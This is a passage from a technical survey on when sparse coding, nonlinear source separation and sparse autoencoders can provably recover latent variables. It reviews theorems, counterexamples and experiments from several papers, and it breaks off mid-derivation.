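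This objective gives the right answer for the two atoms at 10°. Since we can rescale each atom and its coefficients, we can compare volumes by multiplying |det D| by the average absolute coefficient of each atom. The product is 0.028 for the true atoms and 0.040 for the perpendicular blends. The blends have smaller coefficients in total, but a much larger |det D|.

Hu and Huang require only that the dictionary be invertible, not that it have low coherence. If each coefficient is nonzero with probability p and then normally distributed, a dictionary of m atoms needs on the order of m log m/(p(1 − p)) samples. For 768 atoms with 40 active on average, their probability bound requires about 100,000 samples. They also tested an algorithm on 20 atoms, using 1,000 samples with half of the coefficients nonzero, and it reached the correct optimum in all 100 trials. This is encouraging because the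 problem is non-convex and the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

Volume minimization is closely related to ICA. *BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) shows that it gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when the coefficients are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The paper also extends the theorem to linear dynamical systems driven by unknown sparse inputs.

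*Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) adapts the approach to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. It minimizes ½ log det(DDᵀ) plus a weighted sum of the L1 norms of the atoms' coefficients, and it strengthens the scattering condition. It concludes that the atoms are identifiable from a number of samples of order (m²/n) log(m²/n). For an SAE with 4,096 atoms, 768 dimensions and 40 active features, the paper's probability bound would require about 1.1 billion samples, a practical number.

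But their condition has to hold for every dictionary of the same shape, including those with two parallel atoms. For any two atoms, the sum and the difference of their scaled coefficient rows must then both have an L1 norm of 2, which is possible only if the two atoms are never active together. Random codes with several active atoms violate the condition once there are enough samples, so the sample count has no valid proof. The identifiability argument seems to use the condition only for the actual dictionary, and that weaker version could well hold.

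Sun and Huang's small experiment suggests that a dictionary can be recovered from far fewer samples than Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires. They generated 200 samples from 20 random atoms in ten dimensions, with five active atoms in each sample. Their algorithm recovered the dictionary with a total squared error of about 10⁻⁸. The theorem would require 93,024 samples for the same problem, even with random coefficients on every support.

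Recovering the dictionary's atoms does not by itself recover the codes, so Sun and Huang separately assume that L1 minimization with the true dictionary recovers every sufficiently sparse code. The optimization problem is also NP-hard, and they know of no algorithm guaranteed to find its global minimum.

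## Does sparse activity identify the sources when the mixing is nonlinear?

Suppose x = g(z), where g is an unknown invertible function and only a few sources are active at once. Sparse activity then determines much less than under linear mixing. It can show which sources are active in each observation, but recovering their values requires further restrictions on g.

### Flat pieces and curved sheets

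If at most k of m sources are active, z lies on one of C(m, k) flat pieces, each spanned by k coordinate axes. For three non-negative sources with at most two active, these pieces look like the floor and two walls that meet in the corner of a room. A point in the middle of the floor has two active sources, a point on an edge where two pieces meet has one, and the corner has none.

A smooth invertible g bends the pieces into curved sheets, but the edges can still be detected. The floor and a wall extend from their shared edge in different directions. If the Jacobian of g is invertible, these directions still differ after mixing, so the sheets meet at a crease. With enough data, an analyst could locate the three sheets, the creases and the point where the creases meet, and from these work out the support of every observation, apart from the numbering of the sources.

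The creases can disappear when there are more sources than dimensions. If the three atoms from the earlier example, spaced 120° apart, mix these sources into a plane, the floor and walls become three adjacent flat sectors. The edges are then visible only if some samples have a single active source, because those samples concentrate on three lines.

Curvature also increases the data required. Any k linearly independent samples determine a flat k-dimensional piece through the origin, but a curved sheet needs dense sampling. Sampling a 40-dimensional sheet at ten points along each direction would take 10⁴⁰ samples for a single support.

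If the sources are non-negative and only one is active at a time, each sheet is a curve. The position along the curve depends on one source, so the analyst can recover each source up to its own invertible function. The analyst can no longer do this when two sources are active at once.

### Right supports, wrong values

A constructed example with the same three sources illustrates the problem. Replace

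(z₁, z₂, 0) by (z₁(1 + z₂), z₂, 0)

and leave (z₁, 0, z₃) and (0, z₂, z₃) unchanged. The formula changes nothing when z₁ or z₂ is zero, so the three pieces still fit together along their edges. Dividing by 1 + z₂ reverses the change, and every source that was zero stays zero.

| True sources | Recovered sources |
|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 3) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 0) |
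| (2, 3, 0) | (8, 3, 0) |

All the supports are right, but the first recovered value ranges from 2 to 8 while z₁ stays at 2.

Requiring smoothness does not exclude this solution. The single formula T(z) = (z₁(1 + z₂), z₂, z₃) gives the right result on all three pieces. It is smooth, and its Jacobian determinant is 1 + z₂, which is never zero. If g is smooth and invertible, so is the alternative mixing function g∘T⁻¹.

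Independence does not help either, even if the analyst knows the distribution of every source. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 whenever both are active. The fading rotation from the counterexamples to nonlinear ICA could be applied to a small disk in the middle of that square. The edges would not move, so the supports would still be right, but the recovered values inside the disk would blend both sources. So if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function and two or more sources are active together, sparse activity and independence alone do not determine the sources' values.

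This ambiguity matters to anyone who compares the source's strength across inputs or tries to change it by a set amount, but not to someone who only wants to know which inputs activate the source.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*, give a counterexample with two Gaussian sources, each of which is inactive half of the time. Their mixing function simplifies to

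x₁ = 2 sinh(z₁/√2) cosh(z₂/√2)
x₂ = 2 sinh(z₂/√2) cosh(z₁/√2).

x₁ depends on both sources, since it is 1.54 when z = (1, 0) and 1.94 when z = (1, 1). The observations themselves still look like a valid sparse code, because each observed variable is zero exactly when the corresponding source is zero.

### When the remaining map is linear on each piece

Sparse activity does determine the values if the map T from the true to the recovered sources is linear on each piece. Take the three-source example again, and suppose that T preserves the supports and the numbering. On the piece for z₁ and z₂, it maps each axis to itself, so it can only rescale:

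(z₁, z₂, 0) → (a₁z₁, a₂z₂, 0).

Likewise, on the piece for z₁ and z₃,

(z₁, 0, z₃) → (b₁z₁, 0, b₃z₃).

Both formulas apply on the shared edge (z₁, 0, 0), so a₁ = b₁. Each source therefore has the same scale factor on every piece.

This proof assumes that T preserves the supports. For a T that is linear everywhere, Xu and colleagues derive this from two conditions. First, for any two sources, each must sometimes be active without the other, as in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem. Second, the recovered code must have, on average, no more nonzero entries than the true one. The second condition excludes blends for the same reason as in sparse shift autoencoders. For example, if two sources are independently active half of the time, a blend of them is active three quarters of the time. The sources can depend on one another, and which of them are active can depend on their values.

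### Piecewise linear mixing with known groups

The remaining step is to find conditions that make T linear. Xu and colleagues do this for mixing functions that are continuous, invertible and piecewise linear, such as suitable neural networks with leaky ReLU activations. Their motivating example is a fixed camera that photographs a car park, where different cars are present on different days. They model the sources as a Gaussian vector, whose entries may be correlated, multiplied by a mask of zeros and ones that is independent of that vector.

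The analyst must know which observations share a mask, but need not know which sources the mask hides. The encoder and decoder must be piecewise linear and reconstruct the data perfectly, and the encoder's output must be Gaussian within each such group of observations. Together with the two conditions from the linear case, these conditions identify the sources up to permutation and scaling.

The Gaussian requirement removes the bends, because a continuous piecewise linear map that turns one Gaussian distribution into another has no bends on the support of the first. For example, halving the negative values of a standard normal variable doubles the density just below zero, so the result is not normal. Without bends, T is linear on each piece up to a shift, and the pieces join into a single linear map because they share coordinate axes.

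This guarantee is fragile because piecewise linear functions can approximate any smooth function, including a version of the disk rotation that preserves a Gaussian distribution. With enough linear pieces, the recovered variables could be as close to Gaussian as we like and still mix two sources. The theorem excludes such solutions only by requiring an exactly Gaussian output, which no finite sample can confirm.

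Enforcing the Gaussian condition was also the weak point in the experiments. Xu and colleagues penalized skewness and excess kurtosis, but the recovered variables remained clearly non-Gaussian. With ten sources and a ten-layer mixing network, the MCC was only 0.35, rising to 0.80 when training also used the masks. With linear mixing, it was 0.996 for ten sources without group information.

The method did better on rendered images. Its MCC was between 0.93 and 0.96 on images of two to eight balls that moved in and out of view. It averaged 0.83 on images of three-dimensional objects with ten sources, even though the rendering was not piecewise linear.

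### Piecewise linear mixing without known groups

Xu, Lachapelle and Magliacane (2026), in *Identifiability of Potentially Degenerate Gaussian Mixture Models With Piecewise Affine Mixing*, remove the need to know the groups. They treat the sources as a mixture of Gaussian components, one for each support. These components can be flat, because an inactive source has no variance. The paper proves three results, each with stronger assumptions than the last:

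1. If the encoder's output is also a mixture of Gaussians and the reconstruction is perfect, T is linear up to a shift on each component.
2. If the components also share a point and a common basis, T is linear up to a shift everywhere.
3. If that basis consists of the coordinate axes, the two conditions from the linear case leave only permutation and scaling.

The common basis matters because a function can be linear on several pieces without being linear overall. For example, a function can be zero on the lines through the origin along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and equal to z₁ on the line through the origin along (1, 1). It is linear on each line, but no linear function on the whole plane matches it on all three, because a linear function that is zero on the first two lines is zero everywhere.

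All three results also require that when two components of the same dimension overlap, some shared point lies at a different distance from each component's mean, measured relative to that component's spread. Xu and colleagues prove that random parameters satisfy this with probability one, and describe the exceptions as highly symmetric or fine-tuned. But the exceptions include independent sources centred on zero, a standard model in sparse coding. In that model, the component for sources 1 and 2 overlaps the component for sources 1 and 3 along the first axis, where every point is equally far from both means by this measure.

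For example, suppose three sources are active one at a time, equally often, and have standard normal values when active. An alternative representation can swap the negative halves of the first two, so that ẑ₁ equals z₁ when z₁ is positive and z₂ when z₂ is negative, while ẑ₂ takes the other two halves. A continuous, invertible piecewise linear map can make this swap. The recovered variables then have the same distribution as the true sources, but the correlation between ẑ₁ and z₁ is only 0.5.

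Many SAEs use non-negative coefficients, which would rule out this exchange because they have no negative halves. But non-negative sources that vary cannot be Gaussian, so the theorem does not cover them.

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, then looked for an affine transformation that would give its code a small L1 norm. The basic simulation had ten sources, half of them active in each sample, and a ten-layer mixing network. After the first stage, a linear regression between the true sources and the code had an R² of 0.94. The table shows the MCC after the second stage.

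| Simulation | MCC |
|---|---|
| Basic setting | 0.97 |
| No sparsity constraint | 0.57 |
| 40 sources instead of ten | 0.94 |
| One active source per sample | 0.45 |
| Sources rotated by 45° | 0.62 |
| Exponential instead of Gaussian distributions | 0.96 |
| Sigmoid activations in the mixing network | 0.32 |

The sparsity constraint matters, and the method also works when the sources are not Gaussian. It scored 0.97 on ten independent sources even though they violate the condition on overlapping components, so violating this condition does not always prevent recovery.

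The low score with one active source is more worrying for SAEs, because they typically activate a small percentage of their features. Xu and colleagues suggest that very sparse data allow more freedom in arranging the components, which makes the Gaussian condition harder to enforce. An exchange of halves may also lower the score, because every source in this simulation is centred on its inactive value.

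In the test with rotated sources, the data are sparse along the original axes, but the score measures how well the recovered variables match the rotated ones. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the method failed. A method that relies on sparsity can only find directions along which the data are sparse, and these may not be the variables that a researcher has in mind.

These simulations are not a strict test of the theorem. The first stage penalized the squared size of the code but did not check that the code followed a mixture of Gaussians. The mixing networks were also only mildly nonlinear, because each activation function changed the slope at zero by at most half.

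The method would be hard to use at the scale of an SAE, because its second stage took 2,500 epochs to converge with five sources and 800,000 with fifty, and did not fully converge with a hundred.

In a test on images of two balls, the method recovered each ball's position as a block but could not separate its horizontal and vertical coordinates, which were always active together. Each ball moved freely most of the time but sometimes stayed at a fixed position, which made both coordinates inactive at once. When each coordinate could be fixed on its own, the method separated all four, with an MCC of 0.97. With six balls that often overlapped in the image, it did not reliably recover even the blocks, and the R² ranged from 0.11 to 0.74 depending on the ball.

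### Post-nonlinear mixtures with more sources than observations

All these piecewise linear theorems require at least as many observations as sources, which excludes superposition. *Postnonlinear Overcomplete Blind Source Separation Using Sparse Sources* (Theis and Amari, 2004) allows more sources than observations, but only for post-nonlinear mixtures, which distort each observation separately after linear mixing. The sources do not have to be independent, but with n observations, at most n − 1 sources can be active at once. Theis and Amari show that this model is identifiable. Their algorithm first detects the distortion of each observation and then solves the remaining linear problem.

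A small case shows how sparsity can reveal the distortions. Suppose there are two observations and only one source is active at a time. Before the distortion, the samples lie on lines through the origin, one for each source. The distortions bend these lines into curves, and the analyst looks for a correction to each observation that straightens all the curves.

Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the distortions that remain after the correction, with φ₁(0) = φ₂(0) = 0. If two of the original lines were x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = 2x₁, and both are straight again, then

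φ₂(t) = cφ₁(t) and φ₂(2t) = c′φ₁(t)

for some constants c and c′. Doubling the input of φ₂ therefore always multiplies its output by the same factor. If φ₂ is smooth and has a nonzero slope at zero, that factor must be 2. It follows that φ₂(t) = 2ʲφ₂(t/2ʲ) for every whole number j. As j grows, the right-hand side approaches φ₂′(0)t, so φ₂ is linear, and so is φ₁. Only the scale of each observation is still unknown.

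The condition on the slope is necessary, because cubing both observations also keeps every line through the origin straight. The lines must also be different enough. If the only two lines were x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁, applying the same odd function to both observations would keep both lines straight.

Once the distortions are removed, the samples lie on flat pieces again, and the analyst can use a method for linear mixtures. *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform* (Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki, 2004) gives an algorithm that recovers the mixing matrix even from noisy data. With k = n − 1 active sources, the condition spark(A) > 2k fails for every n above 2, so some observations have several codes. If every n columns of A are linearly independent, these observations have probability zero, because a typical sample lies in the span of only one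 set of n − 1 columns.

The post-nonlinear model would suit a layer in which each neuron applies an invertible activation function to a linear mixture of features. It does not cover several layers of nonlinear mixing, or ReLU, which is not invertible because it maps all negative inputs to zero.

### Cases without a theorem

The counterexamples show that any identifiability theorem for arbitrary smooth mixing with two or more active sources would need a further assumption. No published theorem seems to cover two narrower cases: general piecewise linear mixing with more sources than observations, and piecewise linear mixing of non-negative sparse sources.

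The piecewise linear theorems assume that the number of sources is known, which is a smaller gap. Xu and colleagues do not prove the case where this number is overestimated, but in their simulations with ten sources, the MCC stayed at 0.93 or higher when the model had between 12 and 20 latent variables.

Other recent theorems on nonlinear mixing assume sparse influence rather than sparse activity. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) combines sparse influence with auxiliary variables, and the 2026 theorem of Zheng and colleagues also relies on a sparse Jacobian. Zhou and Klindt note in *Complete or Sparse* (2026) that extensions of sparse coding beyond linear mixing remain limited.

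Even a complete identifiability theorem for nonlinear mixing would not directly justify using SAEs, because an SAE's decoder is linear. Zhou and Klindt therefore ask when supervised training makes a network undo the nonlinear mixing, which would leave the SAE with a linear problem.

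## Why might a trained network's activations be a linear mixture of latent variables?

An SAE reconstructs an activation vector as a weighted sum of atoms, so it can recover latent variables only if the activations are roughly linear in them. This may seem too much to hope for, since a nonlinear function g turns the latent variables into data and the network then applies a nonlinear function f of its own. But Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that training makes f undo the nonlinearity of g. Their argument has two main steps:

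1. Training a network to classify its inputs makes its activations linear in the latent variables, so that h = f(g(z)) = Az for some matrix A.
2. If few latent variables are active at once, sparse coding can recover z from h, even when A has more columns than rows.

They add a third step, scoring how interpretable the recovered features are, because nobody knows the true latent variables behind real data. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in a later journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*.

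If we add the activation vectors that a vision network computes for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, we get roughly its vector for a picture of an elephant with a pink ball, as we would expect if activations were a linear mixture of latent variables. Adding the pixels of the two pictures instead gives a blurry double exposure. In ten examples of this kind, Klindt and colleagues found a significant effect for activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not for pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

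Ten examples are weak evidence for linearity in general, and addition can't distinguish some scenes. A blue triangle with a red square has the same four parts as a blue square with a red triangle, so adding the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives both scenes the same vector. Klindt and colleagues leave this problem open.

### From equal probabilities to a linear map

The first step relies on the way most classifiers produce their output. The last layer gives label y the probability

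q(y | x) = exp(u_y · h(x)) / Σ exp(u_j · h(x)),

where u_y is a weight vector for label y and the sum runs over all labels j. Suppose that a second network, with activations h′ and weights u′, gives the same probabilities. When we divide the probability of label a by that of label b, the sums cancel. Taking logarithms then gives

(u_a − u_b) · h(x) = (u′_a − u′_b) · h′(x).

This equation is linear in both activation vectors, and it holds for every input and every pair of labels. If the activations have m dimensions, we need m pairs of labels whose weight differences are linearly independent in both networks. Solving the m equations then gives h(x) = Mh′(x), with the same invertible matrix M for every input.

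For example, with three labels and two dimensions, the weight differences could be (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the second. If an input has log-odds of 3 and 1 for the two pairs of labels, the first network's activations must be (3, 1) and the second's (2, 1). For every input, the first network's activations are the sum and the difference of the second's.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves this result for a large family of models, including image classifiers, some contrastive models and next-token predictors such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The layers before the last can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but there must be at least m + 1 labels. In a next-token predictor, x is the preceding text, the labels are the possible next tokens, and h is the final hidden layer. The smallest version of GPT-2 has m = 768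 and about 50,000 tokens, so it has more than enough labels.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear transformations, the models' final layers were much more strongly correlated with each other than the three earlier layers tested. This fits the theory, although the theorem assumes that both networks have the same width, and these four models have different widths. Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to networks of different widths, where the linear relation holds on a subspace of the activations. In a smaller contrastive model trained on images, the linear similarity between runs grew with the amount of data and the size of the network.

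Real networks never agree exactly on the probabilities, and near agreement may not be enough. As Nelson and colleagues report, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) showed that two next-token predictors can have a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions, and still have very different representations. Rare tokens could cause this. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. But it changes the token's log-odds by about 7, and the proof uses the log-odds to solve for h. Nielsen and colleagues propose a different distance, under which close distributions do guarantee similar representations.

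### From a second network to the latent variables

So far the theorem only relates two networks to each other. To relate a network to the latent variables, we can put the true process in place of the second network. If the true label probabilities are log-linear,

p(y | z) = softmax(W\*z),

where softmax is the formula above applied to the scores W\*z, then z plays the role of h′. A network that matches these probabilities must have activations that are linear in z, provided that W\* meets the same condition on its weight differences.

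Two earlier theorems give similar results. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) studied contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell related pairs of inputs from unrelated ones. They proved that the network recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection if the latent variables of related inputs differ equally in all directions. Nelson and colleagues point out that we could not check this condition without already knowing the latent variables. Reizinger and colleagues later proved that a network trained on ordinary classification recovers the latent variables up to a linear transformation if the classes form clusters of latent vectors.

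Klindt and colleagues base their first step on the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, but the theorem fits their second step poorly. It assumes that the latent vectors lie on a unit sphere, so a latent variable that is active alone could only be 1 or −1. It also requires as many activation dimensions as latent variables, which excludes superposition. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

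### How many dimensions the labels need

Zhou and Klindt try to close this gap. In their setup, a fixed, continuous and invertible function g maps n latent variables to the data, and the true label probabilities are log-linear, as above. The network has m activations, h, and a linear readout U, so it predicts softmax(Uh).

Subtracting the average row of W\* from every row doesn't change the probabilities. The key number is n′, the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of independent combinations of latent variables that affect the labels. For example, if the labels depend on three latent variables only through z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃, then n = 3 and n′ = 2.

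If m is at least n′, every network with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss satisfies

h = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\* and Uν(z) = 0,

where A has rank n′. The proof first shows that a wide enough network can match the true probabilities exactly, so every optimal network must do so. The log-ratio argument then makes the part of the activations that affects the predictions linear. The remainder ν(z) has no effect on the predictions, so it can be any continuous function of z.

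If m is smaller than n′, no network can match the probabilities exactly, and Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is generally nonlinear. A linear encoder would have to ignore some direction in the latent space along which the true probabilities change. It could be optimal only if no small local change to the activations reduced the loss. The proof shows that this requires the readout to give every label the same weights, and a network with such a readout is easy to improve.

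The second proof assumes that the latent vectors fill a region of the n-dimensional space, but exactly sparse vectors lie on flat pieces of lower dimension. An exact match is still impossible if those pieces together span the space, so there is no reason to expect the best encoder to be linear then either.

Simulations with n′ = 8 and 64 labels agreed with both theorems. With two, four or six activations, a nonlinear encoder always had a lower KL divergence from the true probabilities than a linear one. With eight or ten activations, both encoders had divergences close to zero. This held for exponential, Gaussian and spherical latent variables.

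Under the theorems, a layer can hold a linear mixture of more latent variables than it has dimensions (superposition) only because the labels depend on few combinations of those variables. People usually explain superposition differently, by saying that a network needs more features than it has room for, but that would make n′ larger than m, and the theorem then predicts a nonlinear representation. With 50,000 possible next tokens, n′ could be far larger than 768, so the linear result may not apply to a language model of that width, even at its final layer.

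### One latent variable per neuron

A linear mixture can still blend every latent variable into every neuron, but Zhou and Klindt describe one setting in which it does not. The label comes first, as when someone thinks of a digit and then writes it down. Given the label, the latent variables are independent and exponentially distributed, so they are never negative and usually small. All labels are equally common and give the latent variables the same entropy, which makes the label probabilities log-linear. There are as many neurons as latent variables (m = n = n′).

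The theorem also assumes that activations cannot be negative, that their total variance within classes is fixed, and that training selects the network with the smallest average squared activation among those with the lowest loss. Under these conditions, each neuron equals one latent variable times a positive constant.

Blending non-negative variables raises a neuron's mean activation, which raises its average squared activation if the variance stays the same. Suppose two latent variables both have mean 1 and variance 1 within a class. A neuron that copies one of them has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. The blend (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance, but its mean is √2, so its average squared activation is 3. Negative weights could lower the mean, but they would sometimes make the activation negative.

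Zhou and Klindt tested this on five latent variables, mixed by a nonlinear network, with 100 classes. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the recovered variables were linear in the true ones in every setting. They matched single latent variables only when the latent variables were exponentially distributed and the activations were non-negative. Even then, only three of ten runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates. With a weight decay of 0.03, all ten did, usually much sooner.

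The proof uses the non-negativity constraint, but with that weight decay, a network without the constraint also reached an MCC of 0.97. Non-negative latent variables mattered more, because randomly flipping half of their signs reduced the MCC to 0.05. Unequal conditional entropies reduced it to 0.66 in the most extreme test, but adding a bias term to the readout raised it to 0.96.

This theorem might explain why some neurons respond to a single concept, but it does not apply to superposition because it requires one neuron per latent variable.

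### Sparse latent variables behind the labels

For superposition, Zhou and Klindt reverse the order so that the latent variables determine the label, as when someone describes a photograph. The matrix W\* factors into U\*A\*, where A\* compresses n latent variables into n′ numbers and U\* turns those numbers into label scores. At most k latent variables are active at once, and spark(A\*) > 2k, so no two k-sparse vectors z give the same A\*z.

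If m is at least n′, the learned matrix A maps the same vectors to zero as A\* does. A therefore maps two sparse codes to different vectors whenever A\* does, and spark(A) equals spark(A\*). Once we know A and remove the part of the activations that doesn't affect the readout, only one k-sparse code fits what remains. If L1 minimization recovers every k-sparse code from A\*z, it also recovers every such code from Az, because recovery too depends only on which vectors the matrix maps to zero.

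The experiment used 16 latent variables, eight activations and 64 labels, with one, two or three latent variables active at a time. The learned A came to ignore the same directions as A\*. Zhou and Klindt then tried to recover z from Az in three ways:

- Sparse inference, using the learned A, was almost perfect at all three sparsity levels.
- Linear regression, fitted to the true latent variables, explained about half of the variance, as expected for eight numbers that depend on 16 variables.
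- Dictionary learning, which received only the activations, reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active latent variable. The score dropped markedly as more became active.

Only dictionary learning solves the same problem as an SAE. Its score of 0.86 comes from the easiest case, with one active latent variable and no noise. The dictionary is unique in that case, so the shortfall comes from the algorithm or its L1 penalty. The experiment also fed the latent variables directly into a linear encoder, without any nonlinear mixing, so it tested only the second step of the argument and not whether both steps work together.

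### Gaps in the argument

The theorem for sparse latent variables shows that z is unique once A is known, but an SAE has to learn A as well. Zhou and Klindt say their theorem enables dictionary learning to recover the latent variables perfectly, but its assumptions are too weak for that. For example, the assumptions allow two latent variables to always be active together, in which case the data would not determine their two columns of A. Hillar and Sommer's conditions on the data would fix this problem, because A already satisfies the spark condition that their theorem needs. But those conditions include having enough samples on every support, which is unrealistic for a large SAE.

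A second problem is that the readout may ignore part of the activations, and that part need not be linear in the latent variables. Suppose a network has three activations and its predicted labels depend only on the first two. The third could be z₁z₂ or any other continuous function of the latent variables without changing the loss. An SAE trained on all three activations would have to use some of its atoms to reconstruct the third. At the final layer, we could avoid this by projecting the activations onto the space spanned by the rows of U before training the SAE. The projection is unnecessary if those rows span the whole activation space.

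The assumption of log-linear labels is more restrictive than it looks. With a linear readout, the part of the activations that affects the predictions is always linear in the log-odds of the labels, but it is linear in the latent variables only if each of them adds to the log-odds independently of the others. For example, the latent variables in a film review might be the presence of "good" and of "not". In a log-linear model, "good" raises the log-odds of a positive label by the same amount whether or not "not" comes before it. A network that predicts the label correctly would need its final layer to represent the combined meaning instead of the two words separately. The theorem may therefore hold for variables that directly drive the prediction but not for the ones a researcher has in mind.

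All of these results also assume that training reaches a global optimum with unlimited data. Zhou and Klindt's slow runs without weight decay show that this assumption can matter even with five latent variables.

### Comparing neurons across models

Zhou and Klindt also looked for indirect evidence in real networks. If two networks have recovered the same latent variables in single neurons, the most interpretable neurons in one should have close counterparts in the other. They compared each neuron's automated interpretability score with its highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other network.

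The two measures were positively related in all twelve comparisons among four vision models. The relation was weaker among three language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, tested on 100,000 common words. For recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31).

These results are compatible with the theory but do not specifically test it. Two networks could share neurons for easily recognized patterns, such as faces, because both the patterns and the neurons are common, without having recovered the latent variables behind the data. Comparing neurons may also miss what two networks have in common. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2026) reports that toy models typically measured as more similar when their SAE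 codes were compared instead of their neurons, and it reports similar increases for vision networks.

### Layers before the last

Researchers often train SAEs on middle layers, where the log-ratio argument does not apply because the later layers are nonlinear. In 2023, Hyvärinen and colleagues still described the identifiability of intermediate layers as a direction for research. Nelson and colleagues have since proved an approximate result. It concerns agreement between two trained networks, so it requires no assumptions about latent variables.

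Let r be the function that the later layers compute from the activations h, and let r′ and h′ be the same for a second network. If both networks have the same outputs, then r(h) = r′(h′), and we can convert one network's activations into the other's by applying r and then the inverse of r′. Suppose that r and r′ each stretch or shrink the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L. The conversion then changes distances by at most (1 + L)². If L is zero, it preserves all distances, so it must be a rigid motion, which means a rotation or reflection plus a shift. If L is small, the conversion differs from a rigid motion by at most

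ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two activation vectors and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so if the later layers change distances by up to 1%, the bound permits an error of 2.7 times Δ, which is larger than the whole set of activations. To bring the permitted error below a tenth of Δ, the later layers would have to preserve distances to within about 0.0014%.

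The other assumptions are also strong. The later layers must not discard any information, and the activations must fill a convex region. Exactly sparse features would violate the convexity assumption, because they put the activations on separate flat pieces. For language models, Nelson and colleagues treat the final hidden layer as the output, but the final hidden layers of two networks match only up to a linear map, which could distort distances. The proof seems to need the log-odds as the output instead, since those are identical for two optimal networks.

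Nelson and colleagues tested the effect of L on small handwritten-digit autoencoders with two latent dimensions. The closer the decoders came to preserving distances, the more closely the latent spaces of two runs agreed after a rigid motion. So the theorem seems to predict the right trend, even though its constant is far too large.

### Using ICA to remove the linear ambiguity

If two networks agree only up to a linear map, their individual coordinates are not comparable. Nelson and colleagues propose whitening each network's activations and then applying linear ICA. They prove that if the activations agree up to a linear map with error ε, the resulting components agree up to order and sign with error Kε + K′ε², for constants K and K′. The proof requires ICA to have a clear optimum that is unique up to order and sign, but it doesn't require the true components to be independent.

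The table shows the average distance between matched activation vectors from pairs of separately trained networks, as a fraction of the largest distance within a representation. "Reordering" only matches up the coordinates, while the rigid and linear maps are fitted to both networks' activations on the same inputs.

| Pair of networks | Reordering | ICA, then reordering | Best rigid map | Best linear map |
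|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, final hidden layer | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, final hidden layer | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Without using any matched examples, ICA achieved 59% of the improvement possible with a rigid map for the first pair, but only 25% for Pythia. The best linear map removed only 40% of the error left after reordering for the language models, compared with about 80% for the masked autoencoders, although Nelson and colleagues call the language models' linear alignment excellent. The language model comparison also used only the final hidden layer, so it did not test the new theorem about earlier layers.

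Under stronger assumptions, ICA can also recover the true latent variables. The variables must be independent and non-Gaussian, g must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its data perfectly. On four image data sets with known factors, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65. Modularity measures how far each recovered variable depends on a single factor. The best of three specialized methods scored 0.59, but all three did slightly or clearly better than ICA on the only data set of real photographs.

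ICA also helped with a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier had to detect whether researchers had altered a particular gene, and was tested on batches of images it had not seen. ICA gave better results than whitening alone for all six genes, but the gain in AUROC (where 1 is perfect) was at most 0.025. Replacing ICA with a random rotation gave almost no gain for one gene and lowered the score for the other five.

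This form of ICA returns at most one component per activation dimension, so it could find no more than 768 features in a layer of Pythia-160M. It can align the coordinates of two networks, but separating features in superposition still requires an overcomplete dictionary.

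## What has been proved about recovery by sparse autoencoders?

The uniqueness theorems for sparse codes describe an ideal learner, and an SAE differs from it in five ways.

| | Ideal dictionary learning | Typical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a code | A separate search for each observation | One pass through an encoder |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| Reconstruction | Exact | Approximate |
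| Number of atoms | Known | A guess |
| Training | Reaches the global optimum | Gradient descent on a non-convex loss |

Each recovery theorem for SAEs deals with some of these differences and assumes the others away.

### What one pass can compute

An SAE's encoder computes σ(Wh + b), and the usual choices of σ either set an entry to zero or leave it unchanged. Suppose that such an encoder recovered every code exactly from h = Dz, and that every pair of features sometimes occurs together. When only features i and j are active, the output for feature i is

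ẑᵢ = (WD)ᵢᵢzᵢ + (WD)ᵢⱼzⱼ + bᵢ.

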